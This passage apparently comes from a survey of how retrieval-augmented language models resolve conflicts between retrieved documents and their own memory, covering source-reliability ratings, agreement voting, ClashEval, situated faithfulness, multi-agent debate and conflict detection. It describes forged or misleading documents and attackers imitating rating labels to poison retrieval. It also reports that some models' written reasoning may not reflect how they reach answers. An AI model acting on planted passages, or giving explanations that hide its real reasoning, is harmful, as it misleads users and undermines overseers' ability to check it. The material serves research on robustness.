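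The evaluator separated Wikipedia documents from false ones with an AUC of 0.86, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen Wikipedia document higher than a randomly chosen false one 86% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. For triples, the AUC was only 0.67, but some of the apparent errors may be correct judgements, since a false document can contain true triples.

ReliableRAG doesn't estimate the reliability of sources, because its evaluator's judgment of a claim doesn't depend on who made it. In effect, the method replaces the answering model's memory with another model's. This can help if the evaluator's memory is better, but that memory can be outdated too.

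Asking a model how trustworthy documents are doesn't always help much, either. In a preliminary test described in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA. The score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

A system can also estimate r from a source's record. Checking that record by hand is slow, so *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses agreement between sources instead. Its method, RA-RAG, answers a set of test questions using each source's documents separately, and counts a source as abstaining when it has no relevant document.

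At the start, all N sources have a weight of 1. The algorithm then repeats two steps until the weights settle:

1. For each question, it adds up the weights of the sources behind each answer and selects the answer with the highest total.
2. For each source i, it calculates w_i, the share of the source's answers that match the selected ones, and sets the new weight to v_i = N × w_i − 1.

With N equally likely answers, a source that guesses at random would be right 1/N of the time and get a weight of zero. A source that did worse would get a negative weight, so its giving an answer would count as evidence against that answer.

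In one example with six sources, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* comes back. Two sources give November 2018, one gives the correct answer, November 2017, and the other three give no answer. A simple majority vote would select 2018. But the two sources for 2018 have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights are 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 together. The source for 2017 has an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so 2017 wins the weighted vote.

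To save computation, RA-RAG uses only the four most reliable sources with relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, this reduced the amount of text processed by 99.1%, while accuracy fell only from 0.780 to 0.768. In another simulation, Hwang and colleagues combined nine sources, some right 90% of the time and the others 10%. The accuracy of simple majority voting fell sharply once more than four sources were unreliable, while RA-RAG's fell much less.

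The researchers also tried the method on real claims, which they cross-checked using Google News. It estimated one politician's reliability at 0.175, compared with 0.165 from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For another politician the estimate was 0.539, compared with PolitiFact's 0.606, and for a news account on X it was 0.660, compared with 0.738 from manual checks. These results are encouraging, but fact-checkers select claims that seem worth checking, so the politicians' figures don't measure how often they are right in general. Google News may also have returned articles that repeated PolitiFact's verdicts, which would make the politicians' claims unusually easy to check.

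Agreement is good evidence only if the sources don't copy one another. Suppose two archives answer ten questions correctly, and three websites each get six right and four wrong. If the websites' mistakes all differ, the right answer always has at least two votes and each wrong answer has only one. If the websites copied the same four mistakes, each of those wrong answers beats the right one by three votes to two.

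| | Each archive | Each website |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 100% | 60% |
| Estimate if the websites' mistakes differ | 100% | 60% |
| Estimate if the websites share the same mistakes | 60% | 100% |

Repeating the calculation makes the last case worse. With N = 5, each archive's new weight is 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2, while each website's is 5 × 1 − 1 = 4. The copied mistakes now outweigh the archives' answers by 12 to 4, and further repetition never corrects the estimates.

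Counting the three websites as one source would solve the problem, since the archives would then win by two votes to one. But copying is hard to detect, because accurate sources also agree with one another. Shared mistakes are a better clue than agreement alone, but the algorithm can't identify mistakes that have won the vote. Similar wording and links to a common origin could help, but RA-RAG's voting formula uses neither.

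### Should a rating change the answer?

The methods described so far let a source's rating influence which answer the model gives. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, propose instead that a rating should affect the model's confidence and its decision to search for more evidence, but that the verdict should depend only on the content of the evidence. They point out that ratings can be wrong, outdated or open to tampering.

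The TrustSwap test swaps the high and low ratings on the evidence for 1,584 claims and leaves the text and source names unchanged. Models almost always adjusted their confidence and search requests in the intended direction. But the swap also changed 4% to 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts, depending on the test, and up to 50% of those from Veri-R1, a fact-checking model trained with reinforcement learning.

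Most of these changes were switches to or from "not enough information". In one example, the claim was that US immigration authorities had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures above 5,000 from the agency's own website. When the researchers lowered the website's rating, the model switched from "supports" to "not enough information". That seems a reasonable response to distrusting the only source, and Su and colleagues accept that rules other than theirs are defensible. But the model also made some switches from "supports" to "refutes" when every highly rated source had been downgraded equally and no text had changed, and these are much harder to defend.

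Reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to the ratings even if the reward isn't based on them. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to give correct verdicts, and the share of confident verdicts that changed with the ratings rose from 10.5% to 15.0% in their main test. The increase came from switches involving "not enough information", while reversals became less common. In the training data, every claim with a low-rated source was false, so a model could have learned to associate low ratings with false claims.

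To counter this, they trained on each claim twice, with the ratings swapped in one copy and the same correct verdict in both. This reduced rating-driven changes by 7% to 35% in four of six tests for the 4-billion-parameter model. It had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter one.

Training of this kind would undermine CAG in some conflicts. Suppose a highly rated passage gives Hungary, a low-rated one gives Russia, and the model has no memory of the meeting. The ratings are the only basis for choosing an answer, so swapping them should change it. Su and colleagues' rule makes more sense when the text itself settles the question, for example because one document includes the original declaration. A developer could train for both situations, but the training examples would have to show whether the text alone settles the question.

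### Objections to source ratings

One number can't describe a source's reliability on every subject. A company handbook is excellent evidence about the company's rules but poor evidence about the Warsaw Pact. As Schuster and colleagues note, a 1951 study found that Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, although models generally rank newspapers above individuals.

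Rating each source separately on each topic takes a lot of data. For a source that is right 90% of the time, 36 checked claims give an estimate with a standard error of five percentage points. Doing this for 1,000 sites on 20 topics would require 720,000 checked claims. Starting from the source's overall record and adjusting it as evidence about the topic comes in requires less data. If the overall reliability of 0.9 counts as much as 20 checked claims, and the source got only 5 of 10 claims right on a new topic, the estimate becomes (20 × 0.9 + 5) / 30, or about 0.77.

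Forged sources are harder to deal with. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested source ratings on 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. They multiplied each document's relevance score by a rating for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text. The share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of misleading ones fell only from 32% to 28%. Misleading documents were harder to suppress when they were falsely labelled as coming from a more reliable type of source. The test used only ten queries, so the exact figures mean little.

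A developer can prevent simple forgeries by basing the rating on the address the system fetched the page from, not on what the page states about its origin. The rating also needs a format that documents can't imitate. Pan and colleagues write their ratings in ordinary words before each document, so an attacker could insert the same words into an article. Neither precaution helps if someone takes over a trusted account. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Their estimates need periodic updates and would lag behind a sudden change.

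Reputable sources also make honest mistakes, and other publications may repeat them because the source is reputable. A high rating should therefore count as strong evidence that several independent sources or a very confident memory can still outweigh. For important questions, the system should also look for the original document, even when a trusted newspaper has reported on it. Su and colleagues advise letting ratings influence further searching, which is useful here whether or not one accepts their rule about verdicts.

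That leaves the question of who assigns the ratings. Su and colleagues combined ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check with a manual list of about 150 domains and rules about domain endings. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose theirs by hand and didn't check them against an independent measure of credibility. Hwang and colleagues object that reputation may not match reliability, and that little-known sources have no reputation to use. Schuster and colleagues add that no ranking of sources is right in every context, since interest groups can capture institutions, and people from marginalised groups can be more credible than the official account.

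These are strong objections to a universal ranking, but many systems don't need one. An employer can rank the current handbook above last year's without anyone else's agreement. The operator of a public search service could publish its ratings and the claims it checked to produce them, so that publishers and users can challenge mistakes.

Whoever assigns the ratings also has to base them on accuracy. Pan and colleagues suggest that developers could personalise answers by giving higher credibility to documents that match a user's interests or profile. That may work for holiday recommendations. For factual questions, though, the same method could give a user who believed that the ministers met in Russia a false passage marked as highly credible because it matched that belief.

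## Can the model judge the conflict itself or report both answers?

Often a system has neither a clear instruction nor a useful rating for the source. For example, a student asks where the Warsaw Pact's ministers met, and the search returns an unfamiliar page that names Russia, but the model would answer Hungary from memory. The model can still apply the rule r > p by estimating p from its confidence in its own answer and r from how believable the page's text looks. If that comparison doesn't settle the question, the model can give the student both answers.

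### Giving up a correct answer

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how well the models of the time made this comparison without special training. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the documents by controlled amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifting years by up to a century, and replacing names with slightly different, significantly different or comical ones. Miami, for example, could become Fort Lauderdale or "Miameme".

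The test also includes questions where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. Without them, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every document.

| Model | Memory right, document wrong: kept its answer | Memory right, document wrong: took the document's answer | Memory wrong, document right: took the document's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
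| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |

The abstract's claim that models override correct knowledge over 60% of the time is true only of the two OpenAI models. All six models were much better at accepting a correction than at resisting an error. These models are now old, but the two patterns behind the results still affect most attempts to have a model judge a conflict.

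The higher the probability a model gave its own answer before reading the document, the less often it switched to the document's answer. Depending on the subject, each 10-point rise in that probability lowered the share of answers taken from the document by 1 to 4.5 points. This effect is weak, since even at the steepest rate, a model certain of its answer would follow the document only 45 points less often than one with no confidence in its answer.

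Models also rejected wild claims more often than modest ones, which is sensible but means they more often accept the most believable errors. For example, the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It kept its answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but accepted the document's figure when it was 30 mg, the true dose, or 45 mg.

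Wu and colleagues used the first pattern to build a simple correction, which compares the average probability of the words in the model's answers with and without the document and keeps the more probable answer. Answers read from a document nearly always get a high probability, so the raw comparison favors them. A calibrated version therefore ranks the answer from memory among the model's other answers from memory, ranks the answer from the document among its other answers from documents, and keeps the one with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a wrong document fell by about two thirds, while errors from ignoring a right one quadrupled from a low level.

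### Situated faithfulness

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, gave the aim a name. A model shows situated faithfulness if it answers correctly whether the passage is right or wrong. They test each question once with a correct passage and once with an incorrect one. With A_t for accuracy given correct passages and A_f for accuracy given incorrect ones, the score is

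SF = (A_t + A_f) / 2.

A model that always follows the passage scores about 50%, since A_t is near 1 and A_f is near 0. A_f should not exceed the model's closed-book accuracy p, because a wrong passage can't supply a right answer. The ceiling is therefore (1 + p)/2. In practice, A_f can exceed p, so this ceiling is approximate. On one question set, GPT-4o mini answered 20.0% correctly without a passage and 25.3% with a false one, perhaps because the rest of the passage helped it recall the answer, as seems to have happened with RbFT.

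The researchers compared two ways of choosing between the answers. In rule-based confidence reasoning, the model produces one answer from memory and one from the passage, and a fixed rule picks between them. The rule may depend on whether the model judges its own answer correct, whether it judges the passage correct, or whether its confidence in the answer from memory exceeds a threshold. In self-guided confidence reasoning, the model makes the choice itself. It is told that the passage may be wrong, and it either answers directly or first writes out the facts behind its own answer and whether the passage fits them.

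| Method | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 59.0 | 47.4 |
| Passage in an ordinary prompt | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| Rule: is the passage correct? | 63.5 | 53.1 |
| Rule: is my own answer correct? | 65.0 | 54.1 |
| Rule: confidence threshold for memory | 66.9 | 58.7 |
| Self-guided, direct answer | 68.9 | 55.7 |
| Self-guided, written reasoning | 69.5 | 53.5 |
| Written reasoning after training | – | 62.4 |
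| Ceiling, (1 + p)/2 | 79.5 | 73.7 |

With an ordinary prompt, both models behaved almost as if they always followed the passage. GPT-4o mini would have done better with no passage at all. The stronger models gained most from reasoning for themselves, with GPT-4o improving by 24.2 points, while Llama did better with a fixed rule. In one case, Llama correctly recalled that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago for 21 years, then read a false document and concluded that he had been mayor of Philadelphia.

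To fix this, Huang and colleagues trained Llama on pairs of reasoning that the model had written itself. They first look up whether the model's closed-book answer is right. If it is wrong, they show the model a correct passage and ask it to explain why the passage is right, which gives the preferred response. Then they lie to the model, telling it that its own answer is right, and use the resulting explanation as the dispreferred response. If the closed-book answer is right, the roles are reversed. For the Warsaw Pact question, the pairs would look like this:

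| Closed-book answer | Passage | Preferred reasoning ends in | Dispreferred reasoning ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Russia | Hungary, from memory | Russia, from the passage |
| Poland | Hungary | Hungary, from the passage | Poland, from memory |

The preferred reasoning always ends in the true answer, so the Russia passage gets a reject label, but only if the model already remembers Hungary. If the model remembers Poland and reads Russia, the procedure creates no training pair, whereas RbFT would still train it to answer "Hungary". Llama is therefore never trained to give an answer that is in neither its memory nor the passage, and it can learn a general rule about when to trust its memory. However, each model needs its own training set, as with KAFT.

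The training also lowers accuracy when the passage is true. On TriviaQA, Llama's accuracy with false passages rose from 12.0% to 61.0% compared with an ordinary prompt, while its accuracy with true ones fell from 96.0% to 85.3%. Overall accuracy therefore improves only if more than about 18% of passages are false. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, accuracy rose from 2.7% to 29.3% with false passages and fell from 91.3% to 70.0% with true ones, so the threshold is about 44%. The SF score doesn't show this difference because it weights both conditions equally.

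In 2026, *When Context Misleads*, which proposes a rival method called Intent-Guided Decoding, tested the untrained versions of these methods on five newer or similar models and found mixed results. The confidence threshold raised Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy across misleading and correct passages from 58.1% with an ordinary prompt to 65.0%, but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 59.6% to 52.1%. Although Qwen's average rose, its accuracy on correct SQuAD passages fell from 94.2% to 49.2%.

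Written self-guided reasoning did far worse than the ordinary prompt on all five models, with averages between 6.1% and 26.6%. Bad judgement about which source to trust can't fully explain this. Qwen scored 14.2% with the correct SQuAD passages but 31.2% on the same questions with no passage, so it would have done better even if it had always wrongly trusted its memory over the passage. The long responses may have failed to end in a short answer that the scoring program could match. Whatever the cause, the good results with GPT-4o don't necessarily carry over to another model and another test.

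### Weighing several passages

Additional passages give the model something besides its memory to check a document against. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for the false document in 38% of cases, down from 58%. Claude Opus benefited less, and its rate of using a correct document fell from 90% to 78%.

Passages can disagree and still all be right, so counting them is not enough. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset built around this difficulty. One question is when Michael Jordan was born. Some documents give 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. An altered document gives 1998, and a further one may be irrelevant. A correct response must include both real years and leave out 1998.

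The dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 such questions. Each question has one to three valid answers, and each valid answer has one to three supporting documents. The researchers add up to two documents with a swapped entity and up to two irrelevant ones. A typical question has five or six documents, about four of which support a valid answer. The number of documents behind each answer is random, so a model can't reliably judge whether an answer is valid by counting them.

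MADAM-RAG, a method for handling conflicting documents, gives each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers, decides which ones are compatible, and writes a summary with its reasons. The agents then read the summary and may revise their answers. This continues for up to three rounds and stops early if no agent changes its answer.

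The table compares the method with putting all the documents in one prompt. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. The top row uses FaithEval's pairs of an original and an altered passage, but Wang and colleagues count the original answer as correct instead of the response "conflict".

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B, one prompt | Llama, MADAM-RAG | Qwen2.5 72B, one prompt | Qwen, MADAM-RAG | GPT-4o mini, one prompt | GPT-4o mini, MADAM-RAG |
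|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and altered passage | 27.3 | 43.1 | 38.5 | 57.7 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| Several people with one name | 54.2 | 58.2 | 41.2 | 52.7 | 51.5 | 63.0 |
| RAMDocs | 32.6 | 34.4 | 20.6 | 26.4 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

Debate helped in every case, but the absolute scores are low. In the top row, only Qwen beat the score of about 50% that a system would get by picking one of the two passages at random and reading it correctly. In an experiment with Llama, the aggregator added 19 points on these pairs, and the extra rounds of debate added 5.3.

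Separate agents are better at protecting a minority answer than at resisting a falsehood repeated across documents. When one document supported one valid answer and up to three supported the other, accuracy with a single prompt fell by as much as 8%, because the model tended to drop the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's accuracy changed little. But when the number of documents supporting one false answer rose from one to three, MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell, though it stayed above that of the alternatives.

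That is roughly what one should expect, because a debate between an agent with the Russia passage and one with the golden passage adds no new evidence about the meeting. The aggregator still has to rely on its memory or the quality of the writing. Debate also takes up to 18 model calls for five documents. In the 2026 comparison, it raised Qwen3-32B's average from 51.0% to 65.0% but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 59.6% to 45.9%.

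A developer can train a small component to measure the conflict and pass the result to the model, instead of having models argue. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, call this transparent conflict resolution. They train two encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. One learns to produce similar lists for "the ministers met in Hungary" and "the ministers met in Russia" because the topic is the same, while the other learns to produce different lists because the sentences can't both be true. High similarity from the first encoder and low similarity from the second indicate a conflict.

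A third signal, self-answerability, estimates whether the model could answer the question without help. The system converts the three numbers into a few trainable vectors and places them before the ordinary input. This adds 0.3% to the model's parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Self-answerability largely determined whether the model kept its own answer or used the passage's. The model switched to the passage's answer about 42% of the time when self-answerability was below 0.3, but only 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. The system detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for prompting. With the top Google result as its only passage, Llama 3 8B answered 54.8% of Natural Questions correctly, 3.6 points more than with AstuteRAG.

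The results for misleading passages are harder to interpret. The abstract reports that the method cut the rate at which misleading text overrides memory by 29.3 points. The main table labels lower values as better, but lists a rate of 19.5 for ordinary prompting and 61.9 for the new method. The label is probably reversed, because the ablation study describes a drop in this rate as a loss. Even so, the difference would be 42.4 points, not the 29.3 in the abstract.

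In Ye and colleagues' formulas, the encoders compare the passage with the question. It is unclear how this comparison could reveal that "Russia" is wrong, because the question "In which country did Warsaw Pact officials meet?" contains no claim about the country.

### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

A model may be able to answer a question correctly on its own and still follow a retrieved passage that contradicts that answer. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) call this context compliance. In their harshest test, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions about common misconceptions, with the misconception as the retrieved text. For instance, the text might claim that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The model answered 15% of the questions correctly.

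They then had the model work through the conflict in five steps: give the passage's answer, give its own answer, compare the two, find the claim in the passage that causes the disagreement and check it against established facts, and resolve the conflict. Accuracy rose to 62%. The model evidently already had much of the relevant knowledge, though how much is uncertain because the researchers didn't test it on the questions without any passage.

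On 2,250 ordinary questions with altered passages, the same model scored 63.0% with a standard prompt, 73.5% when told to override the passage if it contradicted established facts, and 78.1% with the five steps. So most of the gain came from asking the model to check. The steps helped most with swapped names, where accuracy rose from 58.4% to 88.0%. They made no clear difference for shifted dates, perhaps because a wrong year seldom looks absurd.

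With unaltered passages, the five steps reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. At these rates, they improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of passages are false.

To fix this, Chen and colleagues tried using the five steps only when a passage seemed wrong. They had Gemini score how strongly each passage contradicted Gemini's own answer. The system sent 30% of the questions through the steps and reached 68.5% accuracy on altered passages, compared with about 67.5% expected from choosing 30% at random. By this measure, Gemini could barely tell in advance which passages needed the steps, although the researchers tried only one threshold.

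They also tested whether the written reasoning determines the answer by inserting the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the model's reasoning before it answered. Gemini's accuracy dropped from 78.1% to 28.0%. Three Claude models from the same period were also 2.2 to 4.6 points more accurate with the five steps, but the inserted sentence barely affected them. The Claude models' written reasoning may therefore not show how they chose their answers.

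The inserted sentence combines a false statement with an instruction to follow the passage, so Gemini's collapse may reflect instruction-following more than reasoning. The Claude result matters more for developers who plan to check a model's explanations. A model can write a sensible explanation of why the Russia passage is wrong but reach "Hungary" some other way, in which case the explanation doesn't help predict what the model will do next time.

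Another problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that if the model can see the passage when asked for its own answer, the passage may influence what it reports as its memory. A separate call with only the question would avoid this. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that how firmly a model learned a fact only predicts which source it follows when the task explicitly involves both the model's knowledge and the document, which is another reason to ask for the closed-book answer first.

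### Giving both answers

The model can report both answers instead of choosing one. For the Russia passage, a model trained like the one in *DisentQA* would output something like "contextual: Russia, parametric: Hungary". The single training target contains both answers, so there are no longer separate follow and reject labels that contradict each other. Whoever reads the output then decides which answer to use.

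Even when a model reports two answers, the passage can influence the one it gives from memory. Neeman and colleagues found that their best model gave two different answers for 82% of altered passages, while a version trained without examples of missing answers gave the same answer twice 92% of the time. But when they asked about a man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, the model's answer from memory was Scott Disick with the original passage and Kanye West with an altered one. In another case, an altered passage named Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis, and the model gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" as both answers.

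The answers from memory were also often wrong. With no passage, only 31% were correct overall, and 7% were correct on questions whose answers had never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The training target for memory was always the dataset's answer, whether or not the model had learned it, so the training also rewarded confident guesses. Oddly, 45% of the answers from memory were correct when the passage was false, which suggests that the model used hints from the surrounding text.

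Later methods train models to explain disagreements instead of just listing answers. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models to judge each document as supporting, partly supporting or irrelevant, then name the kind of disagreement using the five categories of Cattan and colleagues, and finally give a cited answer or refuse. The category determines how the model should respond. If one document is out of date, for example, the answer should give the current fact.

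With fewer than 1,000 training and validation examples, the models became much better at refusing when the documents couldn't support an answer. Their F1 score for refusals was at least 0.826, while no untrained model exceeded 0.429 under any of the three prompts. Training on the final answers alone worked less well. But only 20 of the examples involved misinformation. The method also covers only disagreements between documents, so if the Russia passage were the only relevant one, there would be no conflict for the model to explain.

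*ConflictRAG* (2026) also adds notes about conflicts to its answers. A trained classifier first sorts pairs of documents into those that agree and those with a factual, temporal or opinion conflict. ConflictRAG checks the passages against the model's memory but defers to the passages when the two disagree, so the student would still get "Russia".

A more useful answer for the student might be: "The page places the meeting in Russia. I remember it being in Hungary, in February 1991, and I think the page is mistaken. A news report from that week would settle it." This answer reports the text accurately, picks one location and gives the student a way to check. Answering only "Russia or Hungary" would leave out the last two and could give the impression that historians disagree about where the ministers met.

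Showing the model's remembered answer alongside the source's helps more when the model's memory is more accurate. With the earlier accuracy figures of 95% for the source and 80% for memory, showing both answers instead of only the source's raises the share of conflicts in which the user sees the right one from 79% to 96%, which is valuable to anyone who can check them. If memory is right only 30% of the time, the share rises only from 93% to 95%, and the remembered answer is wrong in 98% of conflicts, so most users would be better off without it.

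Sometimes neither answer is right. If a nurse had asked about olanzapine with the document that gave 45 mg, GPT-4o could have reported 45 mg from the document and 20 mg from memory. The maximum dose is 30 mg, but she might reasonably have assumed that one of the two answers was correct. Reporting both would leave her to resolve the conflict, so the model should direct her to the official prescribing information. A program that needs one value for a database can't use two answers either, unless its developer has arranged for a person to review the conflicts.

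### What memory cannot correct

When a retrieved document is false, a model can't recover the right answer by judging its own confidence if it never learned that answer. GPT-4o could answer only 8.8% of the news questions in *ClashEval* without a document, because the articles were too recent, compared with 97.1% when it was given the correct document.

A model's confidence can help identify answers that are likely to be wrong, but its reliability varies by subject. On the questions about people's names, GPT-4o gave its answers from memory an average probability of 85%, but only 44.5% were right. On sports records, the average probability was 50%, and 63% were right. A cut-off of 70% would therefore tend to keep the answers about names and discard the more accurate ones about sports records. Developers can recalibrate for each subject, but only if they have questions with known answers on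 that subject.

The problem is worse when the model has learned something false. If its training data repeated the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a passage making the same claim will match what the model learned. Methods that detect disagreement will then find none, and the match may even make the model more confident. If the passage is correct instead, it will conflict with what the model learned, and the model may keep its wrong answer. The same problem arises with facts that have changed since training. A system that switches to the passage only 4% of the time when self-answerability is high could reject nearly every true report of a new officeholder.

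There is also a limit on what perfect judgement could achieve. Let π be the share of passages that are right and p the model's closed-book accuracy, and suppose the two are independent. Always following the passage gives an accuracy of π. A model that always picked the right source when one of them was right would reach

π + (1 − π)p.

Self-judgement can therefore add at most (1 − π)p. With π = 0.95 and p = 0.8, this is 4 percentage points. A method that corrected all of those errors but lost 5% of the correct answers from good passages would lower overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues' trained Llama lost about 11% of such answers on TriviaQA and 23% on FreshQA. When a collection is this reliable, a model's low confidence in a passage is a better reason to search again than to overrule the passage.
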